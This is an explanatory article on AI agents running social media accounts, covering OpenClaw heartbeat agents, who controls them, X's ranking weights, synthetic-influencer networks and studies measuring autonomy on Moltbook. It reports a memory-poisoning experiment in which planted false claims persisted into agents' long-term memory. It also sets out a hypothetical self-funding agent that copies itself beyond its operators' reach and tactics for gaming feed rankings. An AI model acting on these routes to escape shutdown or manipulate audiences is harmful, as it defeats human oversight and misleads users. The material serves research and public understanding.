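# AI Agents Gaining Attention, Money and Influence on Social Media

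## What an AI-run social media account is and who controls it

An AI-run account is a social media account where an AI system writes most of the posts and often chooses what to post and when. Such accounts exist on X and other ordinary platforms. Since January 2026 they have also had their own site, Moltbook, which looks like the discussion forum Reddit, but most of its members are AI systems. A few AI-run accounts have gained large followings, and some of those have later attracted money or influenced people.

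Automated accounts are nearly as old as social media. A traditional bot is a short program that publishes prepared text at set times. Newer accounts run on an agent, which is an AI model connected to tools, a memory and a loop so that it can take a series of actions towards a goal. The model is usually a large language model, like the ones behind ChatGPT, and the tools let it open a web page, send a message or publish a post. The operator is the person or organisation that set the account up and can change or stop it. An account is semi-autonomous if the agent acts without step-by-step instructions but a person still sets the goal, approves posts, holds the keys or pays the bills. The term covers a wide range of oversight, from a person who reads every post before it goes out to one who has not checked the account for weeks.

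### One cycle of an AI-run account

OpenClaw, an open-source framework for agents that keep running between conversations, became popular in early 2026. It makes a good example because anyone can install it and read how it works. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes its design, which a family of similar programs now shares.

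The operator picks a model, often one that a company such as Anthropic charges for by use. OpenClaw agents differ from one another mostly in their folders of text files. The persona file, SOUL.md, describes the agent's personality, values and writing style. The agent reads it at the start of every session, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a guide from Bau Lab, a research group that runs several such agents. USER.md describes the owner, MEMORY.md holds long-term knowledge, and HEARTBEAT.md lists jobs for the agent to do when nobody is talking to it. The agent also needs a login for the platform, and some agents have a cryptocurrency wallet.

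A cycle begins with a timer, the heartbeat. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*, a page of the project's documentation, gives a default interval of 30 minutes, or an hour with some kinds of Anthropic login. Operators can change the interval, limit it to certain hours or switch it off. When the timer fires, the software sends the model a fixed text: read HEARTBEAT.md, follow it strictly, and answer with a set code word if nothing needs attention. The model receives this text as if a user had just typed it. The sample checklist in the documentation is about inboxes and daytime check-ins, so an operator who wants a social media presence has to write something else there, perhaps an instruction to look through the feed, answer replies and post if there is anything worth posting. (The regular wake-ups can also leave a rhythm in an account's posting times, which researchers have used as evidence of how much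 a person is involved.)

Next, the software gives the agent its persona, notes and recent conversation, and the agent uses its tools to fetch the feed. On Moltbook, an agent can browse, post, comment and vote through a programming interface, without loading a web page. Reading costs money because AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of a word (unrelated to the crypto tokens discussed below). OpenClaw estimates that a heartbeat can use about 100,000 tokens if it includes the full conversation history, compared with 2,000 to 5,000 if it starts afresh. At 48 heartbeats a day, including the full history would use nearly five million tokens.

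The model uses this material to write a request in a set format, for example to publish a certain text as a reply to a certain post. Often the right output is the code word instead, and the cycle ends.

The operator may require a person to approve posts before the agent publishes them. OpenClaw's default instructions let the agent do some work without asking, such as tidying its memory files, updating documentation and committing its own changes to a project. Commercial products tend to have stricter defaults. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* says that actions that change something require human approval by default, though whoever builds the agent can alter that. The options in OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* range from allowing one action to, for some personal accounts, allowing all supported future actions. So "a human approved it" may mean that someone read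 the post, or that someone gave general permission months earlier. People who must approve every small step may also start doing so by reflex, as Meta's executives acknowledged in Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Muse has a separate program called Sentinel that allows each action, blocks it or refers it to the user.

The platform then publishes the post. It can check that the login is valid, but this doesn't show who wrote the text. Moltbook makes agents solve a puzzle before posting, but *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) points out that a person can solve the puzzle by hand or have a language model do it, and then post through the programming interface with an ordinary script. A post on a network for agents may therefore not come from an agent.

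Finally, other users reply, and the agent reads the replies at a later heartbeat. They first enter short-term memory, which is the text of the current session. When that text grows too long, the software compresses the older part into a summary. Depending on the settings, a model selects parts to save to the long-term files before the software does this. Anything saved to MEMORY.md is available again in the next session.

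This last step gives strangers some influence over the agent, and Zhang and colleagues measured how much. They built a private copy of Moltbook, planted false claims about software security, finance and academic references, and let OpenClaw agents come across them during heartbeats. The claims misled the agents up to 61 per cent of the time within the same session, and the appearance that many other users agreed had the largest effect. Routine saving carried the false material into long-term memory at rates of up to 91 per cent, and the material then influenced behaviour in a later session at rates of up to 76 per cent. Ordinary misinformation had these effects without prompt injection, which is text planted where an agent will read it so that the agent treats it as an instruction.

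Those figures are maximums for the version of OpenClaw released on 24 January 2026, and the developers have changed the software since. But the weakness comes from running heartbeats in the same session as the owner's conversations. According to OpenClaw's later documentation, heartbeats can run in a separate session, though this option is off by default.

### Five questions about control

10a Labs describes the agents on Moltbook as having "delegated agency", meaning that people write the files that set an agent's beliefs, persona and posting rules, and the agent acts within them. That seems right as a general description, but it is too coarse for comparing accounts, and five questions work better for that.

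The first question is who chose the goal. Usually the operator did, in writing. But an OpenClaw agent can edit its own files, and an operator can give it standing permission to rewrite its checklist when the old one is out of date, so the goal an account pursues after six months may not be the one it started with. The second question is who writes the posts, and the third is who approves them.

The fourth is who holds the platform login and the wallet keys. The platform always has some control over a login. Resy, a restaurant booking service, has made clear that it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents, Axios reported, and a social network could do the same. By contrast, *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) stresses that control over a wallet's funds depends only on possession of the secret key, with no verified identity attached and no way to disable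 the wallet in the underlying system.

The fifth question, who pays for the computing, sounds like bookkeeping. It matters because an agent stops when the payments stop.

| Account | Who chose the goal? | Who writes? | Who approves? | Who holds login and keys? | Who pays for computing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled spam bot | Operator | Operator, through a script or template | Nobody, post by post | Operator | Operator |
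| Approved-post account | Operator | AI model | Operator, for each post | Operator | Operator |
| Heartbeat agent | Operator, in files the agent may be able to edit | AI model | Nobody, for routine posts | Agent can use them; operator can revoke the login and usually has the wallet key too | Operator |
| Self-funding agent (hypothetical) | Operator at launch; possibly the agent later | AI model | Nobody | Agent, perhaps with no human copy of the wallet key | Agent, from its earnings |

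The table includes the spam bot as a warning that high volume and the lack of an approval step are poor evidence of autonomy. On Moltbook, 10a Labs found two coordinated spam campaigns that peaked at about 5,000 posts in a single minute. Clearly nobody was reading those posts one at a time, but a script can produce such a burst while a person makes all the important decisions about it.

In an approved-post account, the model may write every word, but a person discards the dull drafts and publishes the striking ones. Followers may well feel that they are dealing with a machine personality. One would need to see the rejected drafts to judge how much of the account's success is due to the AI.

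In a heartbeat agent, the model chooses whether to post, reply or stay silent, but the operator can still shut the agent down in a minute by stopping the program or revoking its credentials. Only a self-funding agent begins to escape this control, and its independence is limited. It must earn at least as much as it costs to run, and Qu and colleagues include in those costs model use, outside tools, servers, transaction fees and the waste from failed attempts. Even then, it would still run on a company's server or depend on an account that required proof of identity, and whoever controlled that server or account could shut it down regardless of how much money it had.

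### Wallets, tokens and paper wealth

Much of the money involved is cryptocurrency, and the large figures are easy to misread. A wallet is an address on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. Whoever holds the wallet's secret key controls the funds, so "the AI's wallet" may in practice be its operator's. Anyone can send funds to a wallet without the holder's permission. A token is a tradable unit recorded on a blockchain, and a memecoin is a token with no underlying business, whose price depends on attention. Market capitalisation is a token's latest price times the number of tokens. Liquidity is how much of a token people can sell before its price falls sharply.

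If there are a billion tokens and the last buyer paid ten cents for one, the market capitalisation is $100 million, and a wallet with two per cent of the tokens is worth $2 million on paper. But if all the willing buyers together have $300,000 to spend, the wallet's owner can't get more than that, and would probably get much less, since each sale pushes the price down. For the same reason, an AI-run account that appears to have become rich, as Truth Terminal, an account on X, did in 2024, may not be able to sell its tokens for what they are worth on paper.

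### How common agents with account access are

Until recently, giving an agent access to one's accounts was a hobby for people comfortable installing server software. That changed in September 2026, when Meta launched Muse and OpenAI launched Dots, personal agents that work in the background through whatever accounts the user connects. Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Dots, which had required a $100 plan, opened to subscribers paying $20 a month on 2 December and became available in Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area.

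Muse has a free tier, and more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up an account in its first month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Not all of them use it regularly. On Meta's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call*, in October, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said that about a quarter of those people use Muse on any given day, which is roughly 2.5 million. Internal data in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, from some weeks after the launch, show similar use, with over 3 million people giving the agent at least one prompt a week.

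Meta told investors that the most common use of Muse is shopping, followed by connecting it to email, calendars and similar services. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) lists tasks such as booking travel, filling out forms and negotiating on the user's behalf, but not posting to a public feed. The 10 million figure is therefore not a count of AI-run social media accounts, but an agent with a browser and a stored password has most of what it would need to post. Whether a personal assistant becomes an AI-run account depends mainly on what the user asks for and what the company permits.

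On the five questions, Muse closely resembles the approved-post account. The user chooses the goal, owns the connected accounts and can cut off access, and Muse asks before it sends an email or buys something. It can use stored passwords without seeing them. Unusually, Muse runs on a machine in Meta's cloud. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) notes that each Dot also gets its own cloud computer. The company can therefore stop the agent, as the user can, which is not true of an OpenClaw agent running an open model on somebody's own hardware.

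People worry that AI-run accounts could lead to catastrophe because an AI system with harmful goals, or a person using one, could turn an audience and money into computing power, hired help and political pressure. The most extreme version of this worry is what Qu and colleagues call a self-sovereign agent, which would earn enough to cover its own costs and copy itself onto new servers faster than anyone could take the copies down.

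## How AI-run accounts win an audience

An AI-run account can't make money or change anyone's mind unless people see its posts. On a large platform, this depends heavily on a ranking system, because the feed mixes posts from accounts the user follows with posts from strangers. A new account can reach people who have never heard of it if the system predicts that they will react to its posts.

### How a feed ranks a post

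X is the easiest platform to describe because it publishes much of its code. According to notes updated on 15 May (X, 2026), when someone opens the For You feed, the system collects recent posts from the accounts they follow and searches the rest of the platform for posts that match their past behaviour. One neural network turns the person's history into a list of numbers, another does the same for each post, and the system picks the posts whose numbers best match the person's. It then removes duplicates, old posts, posts the person has already seen and anything from blocked or muted accounts.

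Next, a model based on Grok, the language model from Elon Musk's company xAI, estimates how likely this particular person is to like each remaining post, reply to it, share it, follow its author, mute the author, report it and so on. The system combines these estimates in a weighted sum:

score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

In August 2026 X released the weights too, as Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* reported. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an independent reading of the new code, gives weights of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the post's link, 0.004 for each second of viewing and −234 for a report. These weights multiply predictions of what one viewer will do, not counts of what other people have done, so the popular conclusion that one report cancels 468 likes is wrong. Reports have a large weight partly because they are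 rare.

These numbers indicate what kind of posting X rewarded in August 2026. X can change them at any time, and they don't apply to TikTok, where much of the evidence about AI-run accounts comes from.

### Why provocation pays, up to a point

Suppose a viewer has a 10 per cent chance of liking an agreeable post and a 0.5 per cent chance of replying to it. A provocative post gets fewer likes, more replies and a few reports. The probabilities below are invented, but the weights come from X.

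| Post | Likes | Replies | Reports | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | 10% × 0.5 = 0.050 | 0.5% × 5 = 0.025 | 0 | 0.075 |
| Provocative | 3% × 0.5 = 0.015 | 3% × 5 = 0.150 | 0.02% × −234 = −0.047 | 0.118 |
| Provocative, with more reports | 3% × 0.5 = 0.015 | 3% × 5 = 0.150 | 0.05% × −234 = −0.117 | 0.048 |

The provocative post ranks higher until the predicted chance that someone will report it reaches about one in 2,600. An operator therefore does best with posts that annoy people into replying but not into reporting them, and can use an AI model to write many variants to test.

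Some evidence suggests that real feeds have worked this way. Researchers at Stanford recruited 715 American users of X in September and October 2024, asked them about their values, and used a browser extension to collect their feeds. Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026) reports that posts that conflicted with a user's stated values were more likely to appear in the For You feed than posts that matched them. Replies seem to be a large part of the reason. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that replies made up only 6.8 per cent of interactions, but that people often replied to posts they disagreed with, and the algorithm appeared to learn more from replies than from more common reactions. The study was observational and covered posts in general, not just those from AI-run accounts.

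X has changed the system since then. Nikita Bier, the company's former head of product, told users in August 2026 that predicted replies had been the largest contributor to ragebait. Bier said that a "15x boost" for replies to friends' posts, introduced the month before, had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. The boost looks smaller in the code. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the system adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5 when two people follow each other, which makes the weight four times as large. Even so, a stranger's provocative post now competes with friends' posts that score far more for each expected reply. An AI-run account could perhaps recover some of the advantage it lost by following back everyone who follows it, which takes an agent almost no effort.

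### Where frequent posting stops working

The ranking model scores each post independently, so publishing many similar posts doesn't lower their initial scores. X then reduces the scores of posts by the same author that compete for one viewer's feed. The first keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5 per cent and the third 43.75 per cent, with a floor of 25 per cent. A heartbeat agent that posts eight times in a morning therefore gets roughly the total score of three and a half posts, while eight accounts with one post each would keep their full scores. This gives an operator a reason to run many accounts instead of one busy account, although a later step in the ranking also pushes down posts that closely resemble each other.

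When a post comes from an account the user doesn't follow, X also multiplies its score by 0.75 and applies stricter spam filters, which catch more legitimate posts too. An account can therefore stay visible to its followers but lose its ability to find new ones. X gives some help to authors with fewer than 1,000 followers. If one of their posts has had fewer than 1,000 views, X may raise it to around fifteenth place in a user's feed, but it raises only one such post at a time.

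Audience fatigue should affect the score much like any other change in behaviour. If people stop liking an account's posts, or mute it, the model should predict less engagement the next time. The code doesn't show how fast this happens. People may also turn against whoever is behind the accounts. Landymore (2026) reports in *Dating App Cofounder Bails After Scandal Over Using Fake AI-Generated Influencers* that a cofounder of the dating app Goose suddenly left the company after a scandal over its AI-generated influencers.

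### Publishing in bulk

AI lets an operator publish many posts and wait for a few to succeed. If each video independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of taking off, a thousand videos give about a 63 per cent chance of at least one hit. Zuhair Lakhani, whose company Doublespeed makes AI-generated influencers, estimated that a short political video with an AI-generated speaker costs $1 to $3 (*Hundreds of fake pro-Trump avatars emerge on social media*, The Star, 2026, reprinting a New York Times investigation). At that price, a thousand videos cost $1,000 to $3,000. The 63 per cent figure no longer holds if the platform demotes the whole account after the first hundred videos, because the attempts are then not independent.

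*AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025) examined the top 30 search results for 13 hashtags, including #health, #history and #trump, in Spain, Germany and Poland in June 2025. About a quarter of the TikTok results contained AI-generated imagery, and accounts that specialise in mass-producing such content had posted over 80 per cent of it. Only about half of the AI content on TikTok had a label.

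On Instagram, the researchers found only 13 posts with AI imagery among the top results. Mass-producing accounts posted a little over 15 per cent of those, which would be two. This is close to a null result and suggests that success on one platform may not transfer to another, at least for these hashtags.

Stanusch and colleagues call the mass producers "Agentic AI Accounts", but the category covers any account that specialises in automatically producing and distributing AI content. A person with a video generator and a scheduling tool seems to fit. The study also used search results because personal feeds depend heavily on what each user has watched. It therefore measures how common AI imagery was near the top of search results, not whether a typical AI-generated video does better than a typical human one. If the mass producers post a hundred times as often as everyone else, they could fill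 a quarter of the results even though nearly all their videos fail.

### Synthetic influencers

A synthetic influencer is an invented person shown in AI-generated pictures or videos. Aitana López, supposedly a 25-year-old fitness enthusiast from Barcelona, had hundreds of thousands of followers by May 2025. According to *The Influence Evolution* (Muñoz and Pericàs Riera, 2025), staff at the modelling agency The Clueless design and manage everything about the character, and no fully AI-generated influencer yet existed when the paper was written. On that description, López's account isn't AI-run, since people decide what to post. Its audience shows that a synthetic face can attract followers, but not whether an AI system can manage the account.

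Nobody has established who runs the political accounts that the New York Times investigated. From January 2026 the newspaper tracked AI-generated pro-Trump posts on TikTok, and by April it had found at least 304 accounts sharing them. Researchers at Purdue University found another dozen across TikTok, Instagram and Facebook, and an analyst at the security company Alethea found nine on YouTube. Neither the newspaper nor the researchers it consulted found similar left-leaning networks.

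Several of the accounts had more than 35,000 followers, and some posts had over 500,000 views. None of the accounts the newspaper reviewed identified itself as AI-generated. They shared captions, profile pictures and characters, and some followed one another. One account posted 37 videos from early February onwards and changed its character's appearance six times, including from brown eyes to blue. Another character had a heavy foreign accent in its first two posts and an American one the next day. These changes might come from an operator testing what works or from a system that generates each video largely independently of the last, but the posts alone aren't enough to tell which.

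TikTok reviewed all 304 accounts and reported no sign of a covert influence operation. It concluded that they belonged to spammers seeking engagement, and began removing them. That is plausible, since a spammer, like a propagandist, would choose political content if it drew more replies. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a similar mixture of motives in accounts with AI-generated women posing as soldiers, truckers and police officers. One of these, a supposed soldier called Jessica Foster, combined pro-Trump posts with pictures of her feet. Thousands of people who commented on such accounts seemed to believe the women were real.

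### Fleets of phones

Doublespeed is better documented, mainly because of a hacker. 404 Media's *a16z-Backed Startup Sells Thousands of ‘Synthetic Influencers’ to Manipulate Social Media* reported that the company has $1 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and offers clients a way to "orchestrate actions on thousands of social accounts". This breaks the rules of every major platform. To avoid detection, Doublespeed runs the accounts from a phone farm, a bank of real smartphones that computers control to imitate ordinary users. Each phone connects to the internet through a proxy, an intermediary server that hides where the traffic comes from.

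The hacker gained access to the company's systems in the autumn of 2025 and gave 404 Media a list of its accounts. The company had about 1,100 phones and more than 400 TikTok accounts. Around 200 of the accounts promoted products, mostly without disclosing that the posts were advertisements. The others may have been "warming up", the company's term for making an account look authentic before it sells anything. One account showed a middle-aged woman called Chloe Davis in almost 200 slideshows about her aches and pains, each ending with a picture of somebody using a particular massage roller. TikTok labelled the accounts as AI-generated only after the journalists asked about them.

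Doublespeed's audience figures are much weaker evidence. *How to Make Viral Content 100% Using AI in 2025*, a post by Morgan on a software vendor's blog, reports that Doublespeed's clients got 4.7 million views in under four weeks from 15 accounts. That averages about 313,000 views per account, but one or two hits could have produced most of the total. Nothing indicates how the company's other accounts did over the same weeks.

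People still do part of the work. Doublespeed says they do about 5 per cent of it, the "final touches", according to Ynetnews' *Public opinion for sale*. Gizmodo's *The New Meta for Silicon Valley Startups Is Nihilism* reported in July 2026 that the accounts still needed human input. Five per cent of the work could include most of the important decisions, such as which product to promote and which videos to discard. In the terms used earlier, the accounts lie somewhere between an approved-post account and a heartbeat agent, and the operator and its clients choose the goals.

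A fleet also has a weakness that separate accounts don't, because anyone who gets into its central system may be able to use every account. 404 Media reported in *Hacker Compromises a16z-Backed Phone Farm* that, in a later break-in, a hacker tried to make Doublespeed's accounts post memes calling the company's investor the "antichrist".

### Help from famous people

An AI-run account can skip much of this if somebody with a large audience shares its posts. Donald Trump reposted content from at least one of the AI-generated accounts in the New York Times investigation, which featured a platinum blonde character making unfounded claims about California's governor. The account posted its first videos in mid-January and had more than 51,000 TikTok followers by April 2026. The newspaper gave no count from just before the repost, so it isn't clear how many followers came from it. Automation could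 not have guaranteed that Trump would share the post, or that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen would make his gift to Truth Terminal, which brought that account attention as well as money.

Journalists can help in a similar but milder way. Lakhani has said that Doublespeed got so much attention because of its dystopian image, and Gizmodo reported that the company claims a waitlist of about 6,000 businesses. Hostile coverage probably helps a company that sells AI influencers more than the influencers themselves, who depend on viewers not recognising them as AI.

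### What a follower count proves

Follower counts are an unreliable measure of how many people an account has won over. Some followers may be bots, which operators can buy, and some may belong to the same network as the account. Others may be people who know the account is artificial and enjoy watching it, but don't necessarily trust it. View counts have similar problems. The New York Times cautioned that bots may have inflated engagement with the pro-Trump accounts, though researchers thought the comments showed that many viewers believed in the characters. Comments are better evidence of belief than views, but bots can write comments too.

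People notice the successful accounts, but only "several" of the 304 accounts had passed 35,000 followers, so a typical account presumably had far fewer. To find out whether AI gives an account an advantage, researchers would have to follow AI-run and human accounts from the day they opened, match them by topic and posting frequency, and keep the failures in the sample. Neither the search study by Stanusch and colleagues nor the New York Times investigation did this, so their figures show that AI-generated accounts can reach large audiences, but not that they do so more reliably than people. Where the operator is known, as with Doublespeed, sales would be more informative than follower counts, because bots can follow an account but wouldn't buy the massage roller it promotes.

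## Moltbook: measuring how much an agent network does without people

For a few days in early 2026, many people thought that every member of Moltbook was an AI agent. A site like that ought to be the best place to find out what AI-run accounts do on their own.

Moltbook opened on 27 January 2026. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, said that AI had written all of its code. Members post in topic communities called submolts. An OpenClaw agent joins by installing an instruction file that adds Moltbook to its heartbeat checklist. According to *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), the agent then regularly downloads a second checklist from Moltbook's server and follows it, checking the feed and perhaps commenting or posting. A person had to confirm ownership of the agent by email and with a post on X, but in theory the agent did everything else.

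*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) counted one post on the site's first day, 44 on the second and about 7,400 on 30 January, when the site became famous. Widely shared screenshots showed agents discussing their own consciousness, publishing manifestos about the end of humanity and apparently inventing a private language. One agent announced a religion called Crustafarianism: "The Church of Molt is open. 63 Prophet seats remain." *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) records that Elon Musk saw "the very early stages of the singularity" in the site and that the excitement drove a memecoin up by 1,800 per cent.

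On 31 January, researchers at the security company Wiz found that anyone could read and change Moltbook's database with a key copied from the site's public code. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reported about 17,000 human owners behind 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. A person could register any number of agents and publish as an agent with one simple web request. While the database was open, anyone could also rewrite existing posts or, as 404 Media reported, take over somebody else's agent. Wiz concluded that Moltbook "was largely humans operating fleets of bots".

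The 88-to-1 ratio is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it looks, because a registered agent may never post. By 10 February, Li had found 55,932 agents that posted or commented and 18,651 X accounts that owned agents, or about three active agents per owner account. Nearly a third of the owner accounts had no followers, so some people may have held several accounts. Owning many agents also doesn't mean writing their posts, and somebody with 88 agents has less time to supervise each one than somebody with a single agent.

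Meta bought Moltbook in March for an undisclosed sum. The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* reported that Schlicht and co-founder Ben Parr would start at Meta's superintelligence lab on 16 March. It also reported that Meta praised the site's directory of agents. By 29 March the site reported 2.36 million posts and 14.3 million comments, according to *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026). *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* could not determine whether any given agent was autonomous.

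### Li's timing test

Ning Li, a researcher at Tsinghua University, tried to answer that question from the times of the posts. An agent that runs on a heartbeat should post at fairly regular intervals. A person who tells an agent to post does so whenever they happen to be at the keyboard, which should make the intervals uneven. Li measured unevenness with the coefficient of variation:

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ mean gap

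Dividing by the mean lets us compare an agent that posts hourly with one that posts daily. The two imaginary agents below each post six times in 20 hours, so the gaps between their posts average 4 hours.

| Gaps between posts (hours) | Average squared distance from the mean | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation | Li's class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 5, 3, 4 | (0 + 0 + 1 + 1 + 0) ÷ 5 = 0.4 | √0.4 = 0.63 | 0.63 ÷ 4 = 0.16 | Autonomous |
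| 0.5, 1, 12, 0.5, 6 | (12.25 + 9 + 64 + 12.25 + 4) ÷ 5 = 20.3 | √20.3 = 4.51 | 4.51 ÷ 4 = 1.13 | Human-influenced |

Li counted agents below 0.5 as autonomous, those above 1.0 as human-influenced, and those in between as unclear. If posts arrived completely at random, at a constant average rate, the result would be about 1.

The calculation uses only posts, because a mention can prompt an agent to comment at any time. Li dropped gaps of less than a second as duplicates and required at least five posts, which left 9,838 of the 55,932 agents. Li classified 15.3 per cent of these as autonomous, 54.8 per cent as human-influenced and 29.9 per cent as unclear. Most agents posted too rarely to classify, so these results don't show that humans were behind most of Moltbook. The human-influenced group is just under 10 per cent of all the agents in the data, and the autonomous group is under 3 per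 cent.

### Irregular agents without a human, and regular ones with one

A heartbeat sets when an agent wakes up, but the agent may have nothing to post. Suppose it wakes every four hours and posts with probability p each time, independently. The coefficient of variation of the time between posts is then √(1 − p). An agent that posts at half its heartbeats gets 0.71, which is in the unclear range, even if no person has intervened for weeks. It counts as autonomous only if it posts at more than three-quarters of its heartbeats.

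This can't push an agent's coefficient above 1.0, but an interruption can. An agent with ten gaps of exactly four hours and one gap of 44 hours has a coefficient of 1.5. Li reports that Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours in the first week of the study, and Li's description of the calculation mentions no correction for this. Any agent that posted both before and after the shutdown may therefore look human-influenced only because of the shutdown. In short windows after the restart, the share of autonomous agents was much higher, at 47.9 per cent and later 39.3 per cent. This is roughly what one would expect if longer records contain more interruptions, although the share was only 9.2 per cent in the window from 30 January to 2 February.

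*Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes smaller interruptions to research agents that ran on Moltbook every 20 minutes. When the server ran short of resources, the researchers restarted sessions by hand, sometimes at a different frequency, so people affected the timing of posts that the agents wrote.

The busiest accounts are a clearer problem for Li's classification. Zerhoudi and colleagues applied a similar test to the 100 most active agents that were still running in March, and 99 were irregular. Yet more than a quarter of the gaps between their actions were under a second, and the busiest agent had taken 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, which is too fast for a person. The programs worked in rapid bursts and then went quiet. These figures include comments, which Li left out, so they don't refute the classification directly,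 but they show that automation can be irregular. *Autoreflection* (2026) gives the example of eudaemon_0, an agent that commented every two and a half minutes on average over eleven days. Moltbook briefly suspended it for failing a test meant to prove that it was an AI.

The opposite error is just as easy to make. If a person writes ten posts on Sunday and has a script publish one every four hours, Li's method would class the account as autonomous. Li acknowledges that operators could imitate a heartbeat and argues that doing so takes sustained effort, but it takes very little with a scheduling program.

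Owners also influence agents in ways that the timing of posts doesn't reveal. Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026), in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, surveyed 53 owners of agents whose posts were relatively distinctive. About 94 per cent had changed their agent's setup during a period of at most 30 days, and over 60 per cent did so at least weekly. One owner said an agent focused on food affordability was "always responding to the same stuff", and so widened its subject to finance. An agent could keep to its schedule throughout such a change. Only 18.6 per cent of the people contacted gave usable answers, and the owners who responded are probably more involved than most.

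Timing would be stronger evidence of human involvement if other signs agreed with it, but the two Li checked showed almost no association with it. One was whether posts contained promotional language, reports of finished tasks or forced talk about being an AI, and the other came from the owners' X accounts. On a scale from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, each had an association of 0.04 with timing, which chance could easily produce. Li interprets this to mean that the three signals capture different aspects of human influence. That may be right, but the same result would appear if timing had little to do with human influence. Li also had no sample of posts whose true origin was known, so the test's error rate can't be calculated.

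Li found that posts from irregular accounts were concentrated in spam. One cluster had 118 copies of a message offering to trade votes, all from very irregular accounts, which looks more like a script than people typing.

### The shutdown as a test

Li used the shutdown as the main check on the method. After the breach, Moltbook reset every agent's login key, as VKTR's *Moltbook, "the homepage for the agent internet"* also reports, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li argues that the reset should have affected human-directed and autonomous agents differently. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7 per cent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 per cent overall.

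The details of the outage are inconsistent. Li says the site was offline for about 44 hours, but the times in the same paper, 17:35 UTC on 31 January and 13:25 on 3 February, are nearly 68 hours apart. *MoltNet* (2026) lists several datasets with records from 1 and 2 February, and Li's data include comments from 2 February, when the site was supposedly down. Li also attributes the high share of autonomous agents after the restart to heartbeat agents resuming before human operators returned, which is the reverse of the result above. These agents could hardly have resumed by themselves if every key had changed.

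The test may also be circular. If an agent posted before the shutdown and again just after it, the shutdown counts as one of the gaps between its posts and makes its timing irregular. Agents that joined later don't have that gap. Early returners would therefore tend to look human-influenced regardless of who wrote their posts.

### Where six viral themes began

Li traced each of six themes to the earliest post or comment with matching keywords, then compared how common it was before the shutdown and after the restart. Li counted a theme as human-seeded if its first author posted at irregular times or if its share of posts fell by more than half, unless Moltbook's own instructions had suggested the theme.

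| Theme | Timing of first author | Fall in share after restart | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human-seeded |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Human-seeded |
| Crypto promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human-seeded |
| Anti-human manifestos | Unclear (0.88) | 7.2-fold | Human-seeded |
| "My human" | Not classified | 3.9-fold | Suggested by Moltbook's instructions |
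| Secret language | Not classified | 1.6-fold | Mixed |

Li stresses that no theme began with a clearly autonomous account. That isn't surprising, since only 15.3 per cent of classifiable accounts fell into that class. Four classifiable accounts picked at random would have about a 51 per cent chance of including no autonomous ones (0.847⁴).

The falls in popularity are also poor evidence that people had been sustaining these themes. "My human", a phrase agents use for their owners, fell nearly fourfold, more than Crustafarianism did, and Li blames a disruption to the site's automated suggestions. If the disruption caused that fall, it could have caused the smaller ones too. The keywords are broad, too. "Existence" and "awareness" both count as consciousness, and the first match was a post about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. That post may be unrelated to the ones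 that made headlines.

Tracing individual screenshots works better. Li reports that Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, traced several of the most viral ones and found that they led to human marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed on Moltbook. This is direct evidence of staging, though only for those screenshots.

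### Many comments, little conversation

Four accounts, with names such as EnronEnjoyer and MilkMan, wrote 131,399 comments, or 32 per cent of the 405,707 that Li had collected by 5 February. They posted nearly all of them on that day. When two of the accounts commented on the same post, the median gap was 12 seconds, which suggests a single operator running a script, although their comments were more varied than those of typical accounts. The 32 per cent figure depends heavily on the sample. Moltbook received 3.86 million comments in the fourteen days of the study, and the four accounts' share of Li's data from 5 to 10 February was 0.5 per cent.

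Little of what the other agents wrote turned into conversation. Holtz found that in the first three and a half days, 93.5 per cent of comments got no reply and 34.1 per cent of messages were exact duplicates. Nearly every post received at least one comment at that time, but Zerhoudi and colleagues found that over the first 40 days, 59.6 per cent received none. They also found that 91.4 per cent of authors whose posts did get comments never commented in their own thread.

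Attention was extremely unequal. Li cites an early analysis that found a Gini coefficient of 0.979 for upvotes, higher than for attention on Twitter or YouTube. The coefficient runs from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one member has everything. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites another early finding that a tenth of the posts received 96.64 per cent of the upvotes. This inequality doesn't show that the most popular agents earned their attention on merit. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the account with the highest reputation score, 235,000, had published only four posts, and that post length hardly affected votes. Wiz warned that the open database cast doubt on all votes and scores from that period.

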